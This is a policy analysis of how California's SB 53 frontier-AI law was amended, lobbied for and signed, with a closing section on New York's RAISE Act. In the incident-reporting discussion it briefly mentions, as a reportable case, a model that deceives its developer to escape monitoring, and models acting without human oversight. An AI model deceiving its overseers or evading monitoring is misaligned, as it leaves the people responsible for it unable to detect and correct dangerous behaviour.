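| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Updating the law's scope | Attorney General can redefine "large developer" by regulation | Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the Legislature |
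| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Company posts them on its website | Company sends confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Local rules on frontier models | No state restriction | State law overrides them |

The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million mainly benefited repeat offenders. In the July text, the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that repeatedly and knowingly broke the law in a way that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. For an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late, the maximum was $10,000, and a first offender could avoid the penalty by fixing the problem within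 30 days. The September text replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. This raised the maximum for a late report a hundredfold, although a court would be unlikely to impose anything near it.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that can be fined, and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion. The EU could fine the smaller company up to €15 million. California's limit applies to each violation, so fines for several failures could add up, but a fine of this size would probably worry a large developer less than the bad publicity would. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, told the Public Press that even a low fine matters because companies would have no reason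 to comply without one.

The same article puts a $1 million fine for an event that kills 50 people at $20,000 per life. This is misleading because the fine is for breaking the act, for instance by hiding an incident or ignoring a published safety framework, not for the deaths themselves.

The amendments to incident reporting seem more damaging. The July text required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights, but the September text requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, explained to the Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. If hackers copied a model's weights in March, removed its safety training, and used it in an attack that injured people in October, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft to the state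 until October, when a warning would be of little use.

The Assembly narrowed other kinds of incident too. A loss of control that damages property no longer counts unless someone is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July text would also have required developers to report the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds, but the September list of incidents omits this.

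Removing contractors from the whistleblower rules made the loss of audits worse. Developers often hire outside red-teamers to look for dangerous abilities in a model. The July text protected these people from retaliation and banned contracts that would stop their firms from reporting a danger to the authorities. The committee noted in its September analysis that red-teamers and auditors no longer had this protection. The outsiders who know most about a company's safety work therefore have no guaranteed role under the law and little protection if they speak up.

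The change to internal-use assessments is harder to judge. Developers use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and the committee had warned in July that the most serious risks may appear at that stage. The public will not see the summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, because they are exempt from California's public records law. But the final law sets a default schedule of every three months, while the July text let each company choose its own schedule for publishing assessments. The state may learn more than it would have under the July version, as long as the office has staff who can understand the summaries.

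Taking rulemaking away from the Attorney General made the law slower to adapt. If a new training method let companies build dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the Department of Technology could recommend a lower threshold, but the Legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt it. Even the July version barred the Attorney General from extending the law to poorly resourced developers without new legislation.

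### A developer with $300 million in revenue

Under the July text, a company with $300 million in annual revenue that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would be a "large developer" with all the duties in the bill. It would have to publish a detailed safety protocol, including its danger thresholds and what it would do if a model reached them. Each time it released a model, it would have to publish the results of its risk assessments and its reasons for going ahead. It would also have to publish its assessments of internal use and, from 2030, pay for an audit every year. The maximum penalty of $10 million would be about 3.3 percent of its annual revenue.

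Under the September text, the same company is a "frontier developer" but not a large one, so it does not need a safety framework. Its transparency report has to give only the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The report does not have to cover whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

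The company must still report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against protected employees. But the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the civil penalty as applying to large frontier developers. If it applies only to them, the state could not fine this company for failing to report an incident.

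A company with the same model but only $50 million in revenue would have been exempt under the July text. It now has the same basic duties as the $300 million company. The September amendments therefore extended the law to smaller developers, though with very light requirements, and removed nearly all requirements for mid-sized ones. Wiener defended this at the September hearing, saying he did not want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

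Setting the revenue threshold at $500 million instead of $100 million probably made little difference in 2025. The Public Press counted only five companies that the bill would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The higher threshold will matter more if newer companies train models large enough to be covered before earning much from them.

### What survived

The September text kept the central duty of the July bill. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must also cover how the company protects its model weights, responds to incidents and manages the internal use of its models. The September text also explicitly requires the developer to comply with its framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal obligation once the company publishes it. If a developer commits in its framework to testing whether every new model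 could help with biological weapons, and then skips the test, it has broken the law.

A company can still change its commitments if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 gives the state no authority to review the redactions, according to the Public Press.

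Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. This disclosure is what remains of the independent checking the working group had favoured, and a company can comply by saying that no outsiders were involved. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the appropriate authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also submit reports. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries.

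The September text added a limited safe harbour, which treats a company as complying with one law if it meets another standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules or guidance for this purpose if they are at least as strict as SB 53. The text also kept CalCompute, although work on it depends on funding from the Legislature.

### Who asked for the changes

Adam Billen of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and "stakeholders". Wiener gave a similar account. His communications director, Erik Mebust, told the Public Press that the discussions included the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a tech trade association.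 When the newspaper asked who was behind particular edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

The best evidence about individual changes is a July letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations objected to the bill's 8 July text. Their position was "oppose unless amended", which in California means a group promises to drop its opposition if legislators make the changes it names. Many of the changes they requested appear in the September text.

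| Request in the July letter | In the September text? |
|---|---|
| Do not let the Attorney General decide alone which companies the law covers | Yes |
| Unify the overlapping definitions of "dangerous capability" and "catastrophic risk" | Yes |
| Exclude publicly available information, federal operations and harms to which the model did not materially contribute | Yes |
| Let companies use their existing model cards, the documents that describe a model at release | Yes |
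| Punish false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Partly: statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt |
| Exclude blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats | Partly: they count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Give companies 60 days to correct a violation | No |
| Base coverage on a model's risk and not on the developer's size | No |

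The match is too close to be a coincidence, particularly on the exclusions, where the September text adopts three items from the associations' list. The changes plausibly came through TechNet's talks with Wiener. Other participants may have wanted some of them too, and the governor's office could easily have had its own reasons for not giving more power to the Attorney General, who is elected separately. But the trade associations very probably influenced the law's definitions and paperwork requirements.

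The letter does not explain the biggest concessions. The associations were responding to a text that contained no audit requirements or penalty amounts, so they could not yet object to either. On contractors, they had asked for a milder change than the one that was made. They did not want the law to classify contractors as employees, but they suggested protecting both groups under a new term, "covered person". The public record does not show who proposed the $500 million revenue threshold. The original figure of $100 million came from Anthropic's proposal, so the final law did not use Anthropic's published number.

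The governor's office probably mattered most, because Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and could veto this one. That gave Wiener a strong reason to accept whatever the administration said was necessary. It is still odd that the audits were dropped in negotiations with Newsom, since his own working group had emphasised independent evaluation and the Assembly committee had cited the group's report when it added the audits. Concern about a shortage of auditors does not fully explain the change, because the committee had already addressed that concern by not requiring audits until 2030.

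### The objection about small developers

The trade associations thanked Wiener for the amendments but still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association would remain opposed unless he made further changes. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright.

Their first complaint in September was that the bill left out small developers. They argued that a small company can build a model as risky as a large company's, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They had support from the working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, such as its size. Newsom had made a similar point about small models when he vetoed SB 1047.

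This objection is reasonable in principle, but the associations overstated it. The September text gave companies with revenue below $500 million basic duties if they passed the compute threshold, yet the associations wrote as though the bill excluded every model from such companies. DeepSeek is also an awkward example. It had become famous for training good models with comparatively little computing power, so the threshold of 10^26 operations would probably have excluded it whatever its revenue.

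The argument was also convenient for the associations, because extending the full duties to small companies would have put no extra burden on their largest members and would have given start-ups a reason to fight the bill. The Chamber of Progress had complained in July that the safety protocols would be a heavy burden for start-ups. An opponent can consistently object that a bill is too burdensome and that it covers the wrong companies, but SB 53 could not have met both objections without becoming much weaker.

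The other objections were more practical:

- Developers should not be responsible for a model after an unaffiliated company has substantially modified it.
- Quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments were unnecessary, and hackers or foreign governments might steal them from the state.
- California's general whistleblower laws were already sufficient, and "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test for protecting a disclosure.
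- A possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive, and companies needed time to correct mistakes and investigate incidents.

The complaint about fines has some merit, because the single maximum fine had replaced a July tier with lighter penalties for paperwork errors. The demand for more time to investigate is weaker, since a company can file an initial report within 15 days and amend it later.

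Anthropic sent a lobbyist to the hearing to support the bill, but the other large developers left it to the trade associations to speak. Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice-chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position, and he answered that he could not speak for them.

### The final votes

Dixon voted for the bill, and the committee approved it 12 to 1. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 29 to 8 the next day, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Some early reports, such as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, give the Assembly vote as 45 to 7. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses also gave this figure, but noted that the roll call was not yet available. The totals probably differ because Assembly members can add their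 votes after the first count.

Both totals were large enough to override a veto, whereas SB 1047's Assembly vote had fallen short. An override remained unlikely, but the margin showed Newsom that the narrower bill had more support than SB 1047.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Office of the Governor of California praised the law's "commonsense guardrails" in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

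## Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and the positions of other developers

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, and no other large AI developer did so before the bill passed. Google, Meta and OpenAI had openly opposed SB 1047 the year before, as CalMatters (2024) reported, but none of them formally opposed SB 53. However, OpenAI asked the governor for an exemption that would have removed most of the bill's effect on it, and trade associations whose members included Google and Meta campaigned against the bill to the end.

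### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said that it preferred federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI would advance before Washington reached a consensus. Amodei had told Newsom much the same in 2024. The kind of law being proposed had since changed, and Anthropic liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued the previous year's effort.

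Anthropic pointed out that it already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. Its main argument for SB 53 was that, without a law, competition would tempt companies with increasingly powerful models to cut these practices back. If one developer spends a month testing whether a model could help with biological weapons and publishes what it finds, a rival can skip the work and release first. Under SB 53 the rival would at least have to publish a framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments.

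But the rival could promise less testing, an objection Amodei had raised to pure transparency rules in 2024. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though the bill did not add the stronger liability he had wanted then.

Anthropic warned that the bill's compute threshold might miss some powerful models, asked for more detail about companies' tests and safeguards, and said regulators should be able to update the rules. The amendments of 5 September had just moved the bill further from the last two of these goals. Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the third-party audits. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the law a step forward but wanted technically robust outside evaluations.

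### OpenAI's request for a safe harbour

OpenAI had made its main intervention four weeks earlier, when the bill still required audits. On 11 August its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about "harmonizing" state rules with federal and international ones. The letter, Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, does not mention SB 53 by name. In it, Lehane asks California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if the company signs a parallel framework such as the EU code of practice or enters a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

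OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the EU code and agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models for capabilities relevant to national security. On a literal reading, California would have considered OpenAI compliant from the first day and could not have fined it for failing to publish a safety framework or for breaking one. Developers who sign the EU code must write a framework too, but they do not have to publish it in full, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted. Californians would have lost the public disclosure that was the main point of the bill.

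Lehane's case for this had some merit. Writing similar reports for several governments takes work, and the EU can impose much larger fines than California can. If he had asked only for recognition of the EU code, the question would have been whether private reports to Brussels are a fair substitute for public ones in California. But he also asked for the federal route as an alternative, and because a voluntary testing agreement is a far weaker commitment, companies could have chosen whichever route was easier.

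He also argued that national bodies can carry out tests that a state cannot, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. That is true, but SB 53 required companies to publish their own practices and did not require California to test anything.

Lehane's most quoted line was a warning against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". In its public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) said the 1970 act had made housing much harder to build because few people understood its wider effects. The comparison describes SB 53 poorly, because the environmental act held up construction through long court battles, whereas SB 53 lets companies release models without anyone's permission and has the Attorney General enforce its penalties. The comparison works better as a prediction, since the environmental act also looked modest at first. Albergotti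 (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies saw SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope.

Brundage doubted that OpenAI's aim was harmonisation. He wrote that the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation, and he suspected that it just wanted fewer bills. According to Transformer, one OpenAI employee posted privately that the company's public messages concerned them.

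The limited safe harbour in the final law resembles part of Lehane's proposal but differs greatly from it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the safe harbour in its September analysis.

| | OpenAI's request | Clause in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What can qualify | The EU code or a similar framework, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | Federal laws, regulations or guidance documents |
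| Who decides | No further decision once a company signs | The state's Office of Emergency Services, by regulation |
| How strict it must be | "Parallel" for a framework; no test for a federal agreement beyond being "safety-oriented" | At least as strict as SB 53 |
| Which duties it replaces | State requirements in general | Probably only incident reporting |

The last row is an inference. The committee discussed the clause together with incident reporting and said the clause might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard. The committee did not suggest that a company could use the clause to avoid publishing a safety framework.

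California therefore met a small part of OpenAI's request. It accepted that federal rules might one day stand in for some of its own, but it rejected the EU code and private agreements as substitutes. Congress had passed no comparable law, so the clause gave OpenAI little immediate relief.

OpenAI still presented the result as a success. After the signing, it said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve SB 53". That is plausible for the federal clause, which appeared in the text less than four weeks after his letter. But nobody has publicly said who proposed the clause, and a senator who wanted to answer complaints about a patchwork could have thought of it without OpenAI's help.

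### Companies that took no position

The committee's official list of supporters and opponents names Anthropic but not Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or xAI. Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) says that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, but GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* describes both as among its largest and most vocal opponents. Politico's version fits the formal record better. GovTech cites OpenAI's letter and the industry's spending on super PACs as evidence, but quotes no statement by Meta against SB 53.

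A company that stayed off the list was not necessarily neutral. Transformer reported in early September that the industry was complaining mostly in Wiener's office, rather than in newspaper articles as it had in 2024. Companies that Transformer did not name told his staff that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. The Verge's *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California* says that most AI companies initially opposed the bill, publicly or privately.

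Meta waited until Newsom had signed before it said anything favourable. Its spokesperson Christopher Sgro then said the company "supports balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction". This is weak evidence of support, because Meta risked nothing by praising a law it could no longer stop, though KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes it as a sign that other developers got behind Wiener's effort. Meta had also set up a super PAC in August to influence AI legislation in California.

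Google's position on SB 53 is even less documented. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) lists it with Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that had warned about state AI legislation, but a company could do that without opposing SB 53. Microsoft appears in the committee's analysis only because Anthropic's letter cited Microsoft's safety practices. xAI's absence is the most surprising, since Musk had backed SB 1047, which would have imposed much heavier requirements on his company.

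The associations opposed the bill much more openly. The list shows nine organisations as opposed outright or opposed unless amended, and none of them is an AI developer. Two associations that count companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta among their members, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, opposed the bill, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*. After the bill passed, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called on Newsom to veto it, according to Lima-Strong's (2025) *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*.

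Dixon therefore had good reason to ask, at the September hearing, why the large platforms were taking no position. When Wiener said he could not speak for them, she reminded him that he had met with them. According to the transcript published by CalMatters, he replied that the companies had not come to the hearing. He then described the position of their lobbyists, who had come, saying that the associations still opposed the bill unless it was amended but had acknowledged his work on it.

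This arrangement suits a large company, since Google could stay out of a public fight over safety while an association it helps to fund asked for a veto. Google's membership shows that it tolerated the campaign, but not that it directed it. The association speaks for many members, most of whom will never train a frontier model, and its staff may routinely object to state technology laws.

Andreessen Horowitz was also missing from the official list, but it criticised the law openly. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, conceded after the signing that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups. But he objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, which he thought would squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies. He also warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes".

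Woodside of the Secure AI Project called the worries about start-ups "overblown". He told Nolan that a tiny start-up could not afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a model the law covers. Woodside's argument is stronger with respect to SB 53 itself, since the law puts its heaviest burdens on the companies McCune said it would entrench. McCune's point about the patchwork is harder to dismiss, but it depends on what other states do.

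### Who supported the bill

The official list for SB 53 has 56 entries in support, including three for Encode under different names. Counting Encode once, supporters outnumbered opponents by about six to one. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 outnumbered its supporters by more than three to one. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because different people compiled them and the earlier one included individuals. They still suggest that the start-ups and founders who made up much of the opposition to SB 1047 mostly took no part in the debate over SB 53.

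AI safety groups form the largest recognisable part of the coalition. They include the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The labour members are the California Federation of Labor Unions, the state branch of the Service Employees International Union and an ironworkers' council. The coalition also includes children's advocates such as Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Children's Advocacy Institute in San Diego.

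The University of California also supported SB 53, and had a practical reason to, since the bill requires the state to try to place CalCompute within the university. A few small AI companies supported it too. In a press release from Wiener's office on the California State Senate website, Andreas Stuhlmüller, chief executive of the research software company Elicit, said the law would provide evidence for informed policy decisions. Jessica Newman, a Berkeley researcher on AI risk, said in the release that it would help reveal signs of threats in time.

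SB 53 is about catastrophes, so children's groups had less to gain from its text than their support for it suggests. More than 20 technology and youth safety organisations wrote to Newsom that children might be safer today if social media had started out with similar basic guardrails. When Wiener mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, he admitted that such cases "may or may not" fit the bill's definitions. A single death is clearly far below its threshold for a catastrophe. These groups were probably supporting the principle that a state may regulate AI companies, and perhaps hoping for laws closer to their own concerns.

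### The subpoenas to Encode

Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, came into direct conflict with OpenAI while legislators were still debating the bill. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees. Calvin described the episode publicly on 10 October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He said in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) that he had kept quiet about the details because he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI.

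The subpoenas came out of a separate lawsuit, in which Musk sued OpenAI over its plan to change from a nonprofit into a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments, and OpenAI suspected that Musk or other competitors were behind its critics. Kwon, who had argued OpenAI's case against SB 1047, said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions". He described subpoenas as a routine way to gather facts from a group that had inserted itself into a case.

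Most of the nine requests fit that explanation at least loosely, since they concern Musk, Encode's donors or the control of OpenAI. But according to the list that Kwon published, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, the seventh covers all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". It mentions Musk's involvement only as one example of what OpenAI wanted. Calvin said the demand extended to his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

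Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard language and that lawyers then negotiate which ones to hand over. Lawyers do draft requests this way, but his explanation fits the subpoena as a whole much better than it fits the seventh request. If OpenAI only wanted to know whether Musk was paying for the campaign for SB 53, it could have asked that, just as it asked specifically about Musk's donations in another request.

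Calvin said that Musk does not fund Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53. Encode objected and handed over no documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied, but Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had polite exchanges, in which Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest.

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Another was the Midas Project, a watchdog group listed among SB 53's supporters. Kwon said the subpoena to its founder, Tyler Johnston, did not mention the bill, which suggests OpenAI's restructuring was the main concern in his case.

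The episode embarrassed some people at OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that there were many ways to engage productively on a bill like SB 53. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accused the company of dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work.

Calvin believes that OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate supporters of the bill. The seventh request makes that suspicion reasonable, but it does not prove what OpenAI's executives intended. The subpoenas had no visible effect on the bill's progress. Encode's Adam Billen testified for SB 53 in September, and the Legislature passed it two days later. However, Encode's small staff had to deal with lawyers during the last weeks of the session.

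Kwon also insisted that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards. This is formally correct, but the exemption in Lehane's letter would have freed OpenAI from the bill's main duties, so the difference between commenting and opposing matters little here.

### Whether the endorsement mattered

Anthropic's announcement cannot have changed the wording of SB 53, because the final text had been published three days earlier, on 5 September. Any influence the company had on the text must have come from earlier talks. There is decent evidence of such talks. The Verge reported that Anthropic and the bill's authors had negotiated over wording for weeks, and Wiener's office acknowledged the company's technical help. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table" and develop practical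 safeguards.

The announcement also suggests that Anthropic was closely involved. Anthropic published it on the Monday after the amendments appeared, and it already described the new provision under which companies send the state confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments. Anthropic could have first seen the provision on Friday and written about it over the weekend, but it more likely knew about the provision in advance.

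It is much harder to say what Anthropic obtained in SB 53. In 2024 it had set out its requests for SB 1047 in a public letter, so they could be compared with the amendments. No such letter exists for the final negotiations over SB 53. Anthropic asked for improvements on 8 September, which suggests that it did not get everything it wanted, unless those requests were insincere. The company probably helped to shape the bill, but nobody outside the talks can attribute specific wording to it.

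The endorsement may have been more useful as political cover. Committee staff devoted the entire section on arguments in support to Anthropic's letter, although dozens of other groups had backed the bill. They evidently thought legislators would want to hear from a company the bill would regulate. Support from a leading AI company also made it easier for Newsom to say, as he did in his office's signing statement, that the state could protect communities while making sure the AI industry "continues to thrive".

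But Newsom already had good reasons to sign. The bill drew on a report he had commissioned, and his administration had negotiated the amendments. Shortly before the endorsement, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. If his guess was roughly right, Anthropic could have added at most 25 percentage points to the bill's chances, and probably far fewer.

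The other developers' silence may have helped Newsom more than Anthropic's endorsement did. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, told the Sacramento Bee that the governor "needs money from the tech industry". If Newsom was worried about losing that money, Anthropic's approval would have reassured him less than knowing that Google, Meta and OpenAI were not publicly demanding a veto. He had vetoed SB 1047 when Anthropic cautiously favoured it and those three opposed it. By September 2025 Anthropic's support was firmer, but the larger changes were that SB 53 required much less and that its biggest potential opponents had left the public argument to their trade associations. Newsom would probably have signed SB 53 even if Anthropic had stayed silent.

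## How New York's RAISE Act was rewritten after the legislature passed it

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The bill had support from both parties and was stricter than SB 53 on several important points. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Bores, who had worked at the software company Palantir and at start-ups before entering politics. Six months later, they agreed to let Governor Hochul replace most of the bill's text with text from SB 53.

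### The bill that passed in June

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered companies based on what they had spent on computing power, regardless of their revenue. A "large developer" had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A frontier model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (2025) gives Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, as an example of a developer that could be covered before it earned anything.

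The bill also counted smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a method called distillation, if the smaller model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million. Sources told Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* (2025), that this clause was meant for companies like DeepSeek, and one of them complained that removing it "let China off the hook". However, the bill's duties applied only to large developers, so a company that had spent $6 million on one distilled model would have been exempt unless its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million.

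Like SB 1047, the bill required large developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and keep detailed test records, and barred them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Under the bill, "deploy" included a company's own use of the model, except for development and testing.

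Companies had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Incidents included stolen model weights, failed safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request. An event counted only if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and could ask a court to order a company to stop.

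The legislature had already weakened the bill before passing it. Gounardes's original, printed in March 2025, required annual third-party audits and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. Its maximum penalties were 5 percent of the total computing cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, or $50 million and $150 million for a company that had spent $1 billion. The Senate's next version replaced these percentages with fixed amounts but kept the audits and the employee protections. The legislature dropped both from the version it passed, so Hochul was not to blame for the loss of the audits.

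It is unclear who asked for those early cuts. Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies one draft in the autumn of 2024 and another that December, and that some groups offered "very substantive engagement". He complained that Californian venture capital firms had declined to suggest changes to the bill and then spent money trying to defeat it.

### Why the bargaining moved to the governor

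A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can negotiate changes with the legislature instead of vetoing it. The governor signs the bill as it passed, and legislative leaders introduce the agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in a second bill the next session. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes this process, which is how the RAISE Act became law.

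The timetable also favours the governor. She has ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on a bill that arrives while the legislature is in session, or 30 days otherwise. But the state constitution sets no deadline for legislators to send her a bill, as MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* explains, and a sponsor can ask to hold one back for months. The RAISE Act reached Hochul only in December, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. Lobbyists who had lost in the legislature thus had half a year to try to persuade her office.

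When a bill is amended before it passes, a new version is printed that anyone can compare with the last one, but chapter amendments are negotiated privately, and most legislators see them only after the bargaining is over. The sponsors also negotiate from a weak position, since a veto would leave them with no law. Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) judged an override unlikely that year because the State Senate no longer had a supermajority.

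Public support counted for less in these talks than it had in the legislature. The San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill backed it, and polls put support among New Yorkers at 84 percent. Hochul could not ignore this support before her 2026 re-election campaign, but it showed only that voters wanted an AI safety law. Polls were unlikely to show whether voters cared about details such as a release ban or a 72-hour deadline.

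### Who lobbied and what they spent

The trade associations wanted a veto. The Chamber of Progress warned that the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* (2025). As with SB 53, this warning was greatly exaggerated. The Computer & Communications Industry Association also called for a veto, and NetChoice opposed the bill.

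Investors did more of the visible campaigning. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed the push for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Bores claimed that people from Andreessen Horowitz were phoning New York's members of Congress and urging them to speak out against the bill. California Democrats in Congress had helped opponents of SB 1047 a year earlier by speaking out against that bill.

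The best spending records are for the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found in state disclosures that the group had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York by October 2025. The network had also spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act, which appeared more than six million times, and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook advertisements about AI bills in the state. The Verge reported in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (2025) that the AI Alliance, a group that includes universities, spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the bill. These sums are small for a campaign over a major state law, and far less than the $100 million that a super PAC opposed to Bores had promised to spend nationally.

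The developers were harder to read:

- **Anthropic** registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July 2025, a month after the bill passed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Its co-founder Jack Clark had already criticised the bill in public.
- **Google and Meta** concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Neither company answered TechCrunch's questions about the bill in June, as *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (2025) reported.
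- **OpenAI** did not answer either, but it expressed support once Hochul had signed. Its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund the super PAC that attacked Bores.

A company's lobbying spending does not show whether it supported or opposed a bill. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and then endorsed the bill.

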